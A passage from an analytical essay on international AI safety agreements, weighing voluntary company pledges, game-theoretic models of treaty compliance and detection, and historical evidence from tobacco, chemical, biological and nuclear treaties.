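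| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies by 2024 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Set limits for severe risks and publish a plan for staying within them |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | 17 Chinese companies | Test for severe risks, protect data and infrastructure, add safeguards for open-source models |
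| White House accord (September 2026) | Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | Strong internal controls against hacking, and work with outside auditors |

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) shows that the commitments Chinese companies made later use similar and sometimes identical language, which suggests that they had reasons other than the content for not signing at Seoul. The main difference is that the Chinese commitments lack Seoul's focus on red lines. Companies that signed at Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below set limits. Each company chooses its own limits, so the promise is less demanding than it sounds.

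The much thinner 2026 accord fits on one page and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Its promise to use outside auditors could still be valuable if the public or a regulator sees the results. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency, not company leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told critics that existing law would punish careless companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

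### Whether companies kept their promises

The record on the older pledges is mixed. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, so the study is better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises.

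Signatories to the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety plans by the Paris summit in February 2025. That March, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published plans, out of 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge led to nine plans at most, which is still a respectable result for a promise with no penalty.

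It is harder to tell whether companies follow the plans. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish detailed safety results until more than a month later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, while Google said it was honouring its commitments. The pledge requires transparency but sets no date for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their position.

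### From pledge to law

Voluntary pledges sometimes become domestic law. In 2019 and 2020, a Chinese industry alliance working under a government ministry drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on responsible AI. Singer traces China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to this work. In 2025, California required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul signatories had already promised to publish such plans, which made the requirement easier to write and harder for them to oppose.

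But China and California each had a government that could impose the rule on companies that disliked it. An international rule needs each government's consent, so pledges can stay voluntary for decades. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992 and adopted a statement of principles instead. They adopted another non-binding text in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty.

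Voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents are a more hopeful example, and they are similar to the US-China incident channel. The International Atomic Energy Agency published them in 1985 to set out which accidents states should report to their neighbours and what to tell them. The Soviet Union still did not report the Chernobyl disaster promptly in April 1986, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow admitted anything. Five months later, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification that drew on the guidelines.

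The guidelines failed as a commitment, but they gave diplomats a draft to work from after the disaster. The diplomats could move quickly because experts had already worked out what to report. American and Chinese officials have not publicly worked out the equivalent for AI, so after a serious accident they might both want a treaty but have very little to put in it.

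## How demanding a duty can be when states must enforce it themselves

If American and Chinese officials turned their incident channel into a legal duty to report accidents, nobody could force either government to comply. Each would report only if it wanted to, or if it expected silence to do it more harm than the embarrassment of reporting. Scholars have long disagreed about how much a treaty can demand of states that can't be forced to comply, and the two main camps give treaty drafters nearly opposite advice.

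### Why states break treaties

In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties. A government has often spent years shaping the text to suit its interests before it signs. After signing, its officials follow the rules by routine, because weighing the pros and cons every time would take effort they need elsewhere. An official who proposes an open violation has to justify it at length.

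On this view, most breaches have other causes. One is vague wording. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. Lawyers could argue either way whether this was a breach. Other states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data. Some duties also take years to carry out, so a state partway through a reform can look like a violator.

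Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, technical and financial help, and persistent questioning, which eventually leaves a cheating state with no excuses. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. They also think a treaty can survive a fair number of breaches, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. For a duty to test frontier models, they would advise training regulators and arguing over borderline cases before imposing penalties.

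The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that compliance is high, but think this is because most treaties require so little. They compare it to school orchestras that rehearse less after budget cuts. If these orchestras switch to easier pieces, they may make as few mistakes as better-funded ones, but that wouldn't show that rehearsals are unnecessary. States also choose their treaties, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance with easy duties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with hard ones, which Downs and colleagues think will need stronger enforcement.

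### Why the compliance rate cannot settle it

A high compliance rate fits both theories, because states will mostly comply whether they mean to keep their promises or promise only what they would have done anyway. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to look at what happens to compliance when duties become more demanding, or compare similar duties with and without penalties.

Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone can measure the general rate of compliance. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, a weaker claim than the one their critics sometimes attack.

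Both sides also cite the same success, a 1978 rule on oil tankers. From 1954, governments had limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with poor results. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that officials could easily check the tanks, whereas nobody could watch every captain at sea. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made breaches both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case can't show which change mattered more. Quite possibly neither would have worked alone, since penalties don't deter owners who expect to escape them.

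### A condition for keeping a duty

A simple model shows how detection and punishment combine. Suppose a government considers letting its leading company release an untested AI model, in breach of a treaty. The breach would bring a one-off gain, G. The other parties would detect it with probability p. If they did, they would withdraw the treaty's benefits, worth B per period, for T periods and then resume cooperation.

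Governments care less about losses that come later. A loss in the next period counts for a fraction d of the same loss today, a loss two periods away for d², and so on. The state complies if its gain is no larger than the loss it should expect:

**G ≤ p × B × (d + d² + ... + d^T)**

Let each period be a year, with B = 10, p = 0.5, T = 3 and d = 0.9. The sum in brackets is then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 2.439, or about 12.2. The treaty can deter any breach from which a state would gain less than that.

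| Weight on next year (d) | Chance of detection (p) | Years of punishment (T) | Largest gain the treaty can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 22.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | No end | 45.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No end | 5.0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which uses a similar model of repeated cooperation, also has no measurements of the chance of detection or the weight on the future.

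Suppose a government gains 5 by skipping a test, because the model reaches the market sooner, and 30 by secretly continuing a project that the treaty has paused. With d = 0.9, it would comply with the duty to test. It would break the duty to pause, even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, unless the punishment lasted at least five years instead of three.

At d = 0.5, the testing duty fails too, and making the punishment permanent barely helps. This is a concern for AI treaties because a president who faces an election or thinks AI will transform the balance of power within two years may put very little weight on what happens in year three.

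A more demanding duty gives states more to lose if cooperation breaks down, but also more to gain from cheating, and the gain from cheating can grow faster. Downs and colleagues show this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even permanent punishment isn't enough. A duty can therefore be too demanding to last, even if governments negotiate it sincerely.

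In the model, a penalty must be at least as large as what a state expected to gain by cheating, which may be far more or far less than the harm to everyone else.

One generous assumption is that the other parties always punish a breach they detect. If they did so only half the time, the first limit in the table would fall from 12.2 to 6.1. According to a historian cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of a naval arms treaty between the world wars, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about. Governments may even want weak penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that trade negotiators keep penalties mild because every leader expects to need an exception for some powerful industry one day. A government with a favourite AI company would have the same reason to prefer mild penalties.

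### Linking duties together

Adding duties can strengthen a treaty by giving its members more to lose. Suppose the testing duty comes with benefits worth 10 a year, and a separate agreement gives members access to chips, also worth 10 a year, if they promise not to resell them to outsiders. A state gains 5 by cheating on tests and 15 by reselling chips. With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and three years of punishment, each agreement alone can deter cheating that gains up to 12.2, so states would keep the testing duty but resell the chips.

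If a state lost the benefits of both agreements for breaching either duty, the limit would double to 24.4. Even a state that broke both duties at once would gain only 20, so both would hold. Linking the agreements works because the testing agreement had more deterrence than it needed, and the excess would help deter breaches of the chip agreement.

Linking can also end a duty that would have survived by itself. If the duty to pause a project, where cheating gains 30, replaces the promise about chips, the combined limit is still 24.4. A government would therefore break the duty to pause, and if the others caught it, they would have to suspend the testing agreement too.

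The United States used a looser kind of link against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The Soviets had built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, a much clearer breach of the ABM Treaty than the earlier sites. Washington kept the treaty in force but tied the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes credit persistent argument, but the outcome also fits the other camp's theory, since the Soviets stood to lose agreements they wanted. Withholding a future benefit lets both sides keep a treaty they still value.

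Additional duties can also improve detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of spotting a banned training run in a declared data centre but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, then p is about 0.2 and the limit on G falls to 4.9. More inspections of declared sites wouldn't raise that limit, but a duty to register chips might.

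Almost nothing deters a state from breaching a duty if nobody can detect the breach. A vague duty can also do damage, because states will accuse each other of breaking it, often sincerely. If all the duties are linked, so that a dispute over one can suspend the others, these accusations put the useful parts of the treaty at risk. Suppose a treaty has ten vague duties, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious dispute in any year. The chance of at least one dispute is then about 40 per cent a year. If each dispute suspended the whole treaty for three years, the treaty would be suspended more than half the time. Chayes and Chayes, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, warn that retaliation can provoke further retaliation and do far more harm than the minor violation that started it.

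Drafters who want a broad AI treaty should therefore be selective about which duties they tie to benefits. Access to chips or markets could depend on a few duties whose breach other states can recognise, such as letting inspectors in. The treaty could also include general promises about fairness or transparency, but states would not lose access for breaking them.

### How many states can hold an agreement together

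We have assumed so far that the other parties are willing to punish a cheat, but if they do so by ending their own cooperation, they lose its benefits too. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that agreements without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share a resource. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998).

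In an example with five identical countries, each country that cooperates gives up 4 and produces a benefit of 3 for every country, including itself. If all five cooperate, each ends up with 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. A country that leaves still gets 12 from the other four, so it gains by leaving as long as they keep cooperating. They will, because each of them still ends up with 8 and would get nothing if they all stopped.

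A second country then has the same reason to leave, and so does a third. With two members left, each gets only 2, but either would do worse by leaving. If one left, the other would lose 1 by cooperating alone, so it would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. The agreement settles at two members, and the five countries together get 22 instead of 55.

Barrett concludes that large agreements hold together only when there isn't much to gain from them. Suppose there are 150 countries, cooperating costs each one 149, and each country that cooperates produces a benefit of 1 for every country. All 150 will take part, because if one left, the rest would gain nothing by continuing and could credibly threaten to stop. But each country is only 1 better off than it would be with no agreement. When cooperation is worth far more than it costs, the remaining members prefer to continue without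 the defector, so they can't credibly threaten to stop.

In the version with five countries, Barrett assumes that every member keeps its promises, as Chayes and Chayes would hope. Even so, most countries stay out. Downs and colleagues may be right that states cooperate too little, but the reason may be that nothing stops them from refusing to join. Barrett also argues that a penalty strong enough to keep a state from leaving will usually keep it from cheating as a member, since the worst a cheating member can do is act as if it had left.

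Barrett's result is partly encouraging for AI, because two countries can always sustain full cooperation in his model and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. But the model assumes that the countries are identical and that nobody can be kept from sharing the benefit of cooperation. Preventing an AI catastrophe roughly fits the second assumption, while a military lead doesn't fit because one country enjoys it at the others' expense.

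The model also leaves out other ways to put pressure on an outsider. Barrett notes that states can punish outsiders in more ways by linking a shared benefit to trade, as the Montreal Protocol did. If members of an AI agreement refused to sell chips to a country outside it, they would lose some sales but could keep their own safety rules.

### When a breach could decide the race

The threat of punishment deters a state only if the state will still care when the punishment comes. A government that had secretly built an AI system able to disable its rivals' weapons could ignore their sanctions. In the compliance condition, G would be enormous and the years of punishment would hardly matter.

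Gan's model of a pause between a leading country and a follower counts a discovery only if it comes in time, because a country that catches its rival too late can do nothing. In its example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2. If the other side has a 32 per cent chance of finding out in time, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

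A detection rate of 32 per cent is enough in this example only because a successful breakout is worth just 3.2. If it were worth 10, the rate would have to be 83 per cent. At 32 per cent, a government that miscalculated, or cheated anyway, would still succeed about two times in three. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

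An agreement would be hardest to enforce when the United States and China were most evenly matched. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs a year to catch up with a leader that has paused. A follower just as far behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Drafters can reduce the danger by making a single breach less decisive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. That favours limits well below the capability level governments fear, because a state that cheated would have further to go and the others would have more time to notice. This is probably the best strategic argument for a cap as low as MIRI's. But a lower cap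 also makes states give up more useful AI, which increases the temptation to cheat for ordinary commercial reasons.

### When both sides fear the technology

Fear of losing control of AI lowers G, because a state that cheats would also suffer in any disaster. Suppose a government would gain 30 from a secret project but sees a 15 per cent chance that the project will cause a disaster, in which it would lose 200. The expected loss is also 30, so G falls to zero and the other states don't need to threaten anything.

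Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model on this idea. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. What they do depends on how bad they think losing control would be compared with losing the race:

- If losing control seems bad enough, both pause, even without a treaty.
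- If it seems somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- In some cases the leader pauses, but the weaker country races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- If neither is worried enough, both race.

Two states are more likely to race when they are nearly equal or when the winner gains a large advantage. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing public and expert concern is making a pause more plausible. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the argument.

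*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the second case a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence is one. If so, each government would keep a duty to pause as long as it could see its rival keeping it too, so inspectors would matter more than sanctions. The paper also argues that no realistic commitment can change what a state prefers when it believes its survival is at stake. A treaty could then help states that already want to stop together, but it could not stop one determined to win.

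*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that each country does best by racing no matter what the other does. Its reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. But its formula for a country's security includes only the country's own AI capability and its rival's, so the risk of disaster cannot affect the decision. Roussel and colleagues' result depends just as much on letting governments rate a disaster as worse than defeat. Neither model is evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe, and the two leaderships may not believe the same thing.

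Fear of catastrophe can also make cheating harder to deter. In Gan's model, if one country cheats, the other punishes it by racing again. But when a race carries about an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep pausing than race. The rival can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. In Gan's example, the threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

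An agreement on the most dangerous kinds of AI needs a penalty that governments afraid of such AI would be willing to carry out. Cutting off chips or trade would hurt those governments, but it wouldn't require them to build the AI themselves.

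## What past treaties achieved with and without enforcement

If penalties matter as much as Downs and colleagues argue, treaties that include penalties should have had more effect than treaties that don't. The largest attempt to check this is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine in one analysis.

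Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, increased foreign investment, according to Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

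Among those other treaties, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice associated with better results. Poirier defines this in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement mechanisms "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". By that standard, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and meetings, was unlikely to be worth the effort.

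### Two environmental treaties

There is less evidence for enforcement than this advice suggests. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties of each kind the review covered and how many had an enforcement mechanism.

| Subject | Treaties | With an enforcement mechanism | Consistent intended effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
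| Human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement therefore rests entirely on two environmental treaties. The effect of anything else that set those two apart, such as a cheap technical solution, could be mistaken for an effect of enforcement. The same is true of their subject, because 28 of the 31 treaties they are compared with are not about the environment.

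No security treaty in the review had an enforcement mechanism, so the review cannot show whether enforcement would help an AI treaty that restricts military power. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members suspend a violator's rights, so either the reviewers found no usable study of it or they did not count suspension as enforcement.

The reviewers planned the comparison in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the features they meant to examine. But its idea of enforcement was broader than Poirier's later definition and included "naming and shaming" and penalties that states impose without a treaty clause providing for them.

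The pooled results also cannot show how much a treaty changed. To compare outcomes as different as torture and tariffs, the reviewers converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cut emissions by an estimated 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another cut them by an estimated 20 per cent, with a standard error of 5. Both score 4, although the second estimated cut is ten times as large. Drafters deciding whether a penalty clause is worth losing some members would want to know the size of the effect.

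Poirier says trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. A likely reason is that governments can retaliate with tariffs whatever the treaty says. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes deliberately leave punishment out of a treaty, to stay flexible or to accommodate very different members, while everyone understands that violators may still be punished. Her main example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment clause although its members have strong reasons to fear cheating. Someone who classified treaties only by their wording would record it as having no enforcement.

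### Who joins, and when

States choose which treaties to join, so comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look more or less effective than it is. If the countries that join an AI testing treaty are mostly those that already test AI models, members will test more than non-members even if the treaty does nothing. If governments join treaties on problems they already have, the treaties will look useless or harmful, just as hospitals would if patients' health were compared with everyone else's.

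Some of the review's stranger findings probably come from problems like these. Yun reports that the review linked the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war, to worse outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman say the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects, including more child labour. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. They may be right, but researchers have almost no countries outside the children's convention to compare with its members, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

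Studies disagree on whether the Convention Against Torture reduced torture or increased it. According to Down To Earth, one found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely.

Researchers have argued for years about how to separate a treaty's effect on governments from the kind of governments that join it. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for foreign goods and services mostly kept that promise. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the promise had mainly attracted governments that would have behaved that way anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can both attract such governments and change behaviour, so evidence of the first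 does not rule out the second. They also objected to von Stein's statistical assumptions. This disagreement over one well-documented financial rule is a reason for some caution about a pooled result for 53 treaties.

The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them from the date of signing instead of ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may matter most, because they bring officials together and attract press attention. If so, AI talks could be useful even if they never produce a binding text. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign just after deciding to change course.

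Small groups did better than large ones, and Poirier mentions fewer than about five countries as the most promising size. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. However, the successful treaties came largely from economic organisations and the unsuccessful ones from the UN, so it is hard to tell from the review whether group size or subject explains the difference.

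### Why oversight seemed useless

Oversight makes a breach easier to detect, but under the compliance condition described earlier, detection deters nobody if the violator loses nothing. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had a formal penalty, so oversight almost always operated without one. We therefore cannot tell from the review whether inspectors would help a treaty whose members are prepared to punish violations.

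Oversight also covers very different arrangements, from a UN committee that reads governments' own reports on torture to a team that can enter a weapons factory and take samples.

### The tobacco convention

Some of the same researchers had earlier used a stronger method to study one treaty, the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention. Almost every country has joined this framework convention, and it has no enforcement mechanism, so it is a useful precedent for a broad AI treaty with light duties. The convention promotes policies that work when governments carry them out, such as higher taxes, smoke-free buildings and advertising bans.

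Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, collected figures for 1970 to 2015 from 71 countries, where people smoke over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. They found that consumption per adult, which had been falling since about 1985, did not fall faster after the convention was adopted in 2003. The result was the same when they counted from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the convention became binding in each country.

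Researchers predicted each country's smoking from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008, the average adult worldwide was smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but the gap had to exceed 364 to be statistically significant. The WHO tobacco convention could therefore have reduced smoking modestly without producing a statistically significant result.

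The global average combines opposite trends. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, and adults in poorer countries over 500 more. Rising incomes probably explain some of the increase. EU rules may explain some of the decrease, since countries had to adopt strict tobacco laws to join. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that tobacco companies moved their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. AI companies could respond to an uneven treaty the same way, and more quickly, because they can serve customers abroad without building a factory there.

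Tobacco campaigners disputed what to conclude from the main finding more than the finding itself. *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), a reply on the journal's website, agreed with the overall conclusions but said the study had neglected the long-term value of treaties. *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment* (Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon, 2019), written for an alliance of groups that support the convention, said the convention was no "magic bullet" on its own and called for sustained government investment. An expert group had already concluded, in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, that the convention had made a major contribution to national policies, especially in poorer countries with weak laws. Both findings could be right, since a government can pass a law and then fail to apply it.

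A later study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), did find an effect on smoking. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 across 170 countries, excluding China, than earlier trends had implied. The margin of error runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

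The two studies also disagree about where the convention worked. Paraje and colleagues found the biggest improvement in low-income countries, while in high-income countries the share of young people who smoke fell more slowly than before. Leaving out China cannot by itself explain the disagreement, because Hoffman and colleagues got much the same global result without China. But the studies measured different things, and the number of young smokers can fall while older people smoke more. Because nearly every country joined, neither study had a proper comparison group of non-members.

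In the 23 countries that also raised tobacco taxes substantially, the share of young people who smoke fell by an extra 2.1 per cent a year, compared with 0.7 per cent elsewhere. The taxes may explain the difference, or those governments may already have been more determined to reduce smoking.

### A ban without inspectors

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons allow a closer comparison, because both ban a whole class of weapons but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or keeping biological agents and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, it has stayed relevant as technology has changed. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the convention does not mention synthetic biology, but lawyers generally interpret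 such treaties as covering new technologies.

Nobody routinely checks compliance. States are supposed to share information each year, and many do not. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Defectors later revealed the programme, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts in case studies meant to inform AI agreements. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, some twenty years after the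 Soviet Union signed the convention.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues say American officials worried about exposing companies' confidential information. AI developers would probably raise the same objection.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value. No government today openly admits to having biological weapons, and a general who wanted them would have to hide the programme from much of his own government. But the United States renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty does not account for all of this restraint. Because the convention has no inspections, nobody knows how many secret programmes there have been.

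### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects declared facilities and watches states destroy their weapons. By July 2023, when the United States finished, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline, and Russia finished five years after it. The other members did not punish either country. They asked for progress reports and new target dates, which is roughly what Chayes and Chayes would have advised, because destroying nerve agents safely is slow and expensive. This patience worked, but Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical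 weapons, so the convention may have contributed more through inspections than by changing what they wanted.

Inspectors could confirm only that a state had destroyed what it declared. In September 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons announced that Russia had eliminated its declared stockpile. Six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

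Syria is the clearest case of a member breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces then carried out further attacks with chlorine and sarin, and Russia vetoed Security Council action against it. In 2021, the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Under the threat of bombing, Syria had given up most of its stockpile within a year, whereas the treaty's own penalty came late and did the government little harm.

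Comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties does not isolate the effect of inspections, because the weapons differ too. A chemical arsenal fills warehouses and needs large factories, while a biological one can start in an ordinary laboratory, so inspectors might have achieved much less under the biological treaty. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification is essential. That seems right for stockpiles that states are willing to declare, but five case studies cannot show how much of the result the inspections caused.

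### A ban can reach further than its inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chlorine, which water companies use every day. Checking every user of chlorine would be impractical, so routine inspections concentrate on sites that handle chemicals on three lists in an annex, and on some other large chemical plants.

| Treaty | What it prohibits | What inspectors routinely check |
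|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any biological agent or toxin without a peaceful justification | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any toxic chemical intended as a weapon | Declared weapons, listed chemicals and some other plants |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Declared nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons |

In 2018, Novichok agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but the treaty already banned using them as weapons. In 2019, members added them to the lists, so the duties to declare chemicals and accept inspections covered them too.

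An AI treaty could likewise forbid states to use any AI system, whatever its size, to develop biological weapons, but require inspections only at the largest data centres. This weakens one argument for a short list of red lines, which is that each extra prohibition would give inspectors more to check. However, states could break the wider ban where nobody inspects, as Syria did when it used chlorine as a weapon.

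Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty are meant to fill that gap. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, at about twelve hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection. Yet no state is known to have requested one. Accusers may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will respond with demands of its own. An AI treaty could include an equally strong inspection power that no state wants to be the first to use.

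### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it is missing. The agency cannot punish violators, but its 35-country board can report a violation to the Security Council, which may then impose sanctions.

IAEA inspections work best for checking what states have declared. In 1992, the agency's samples from North Korea showed that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. But before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was able to run part of a secret nuclear weapons programme at a site that inspectors regularly visited, because they checked only the declared buildings. The agency later drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

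An exiled opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept much more inspection in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the deal for a while after the United States left it, then complied less and less as American sanctions returned. Inspections gave other countries reliable information, but Iran's willingness to comply depended on what it got in return.

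It is harder to say whether the treaty itself has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. In *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the sceptics' argument that most members joined because they did not want the bomb anyway, and that a treaty without enforcement could not have stopped the others. A companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that statistical studies have reached varying results.

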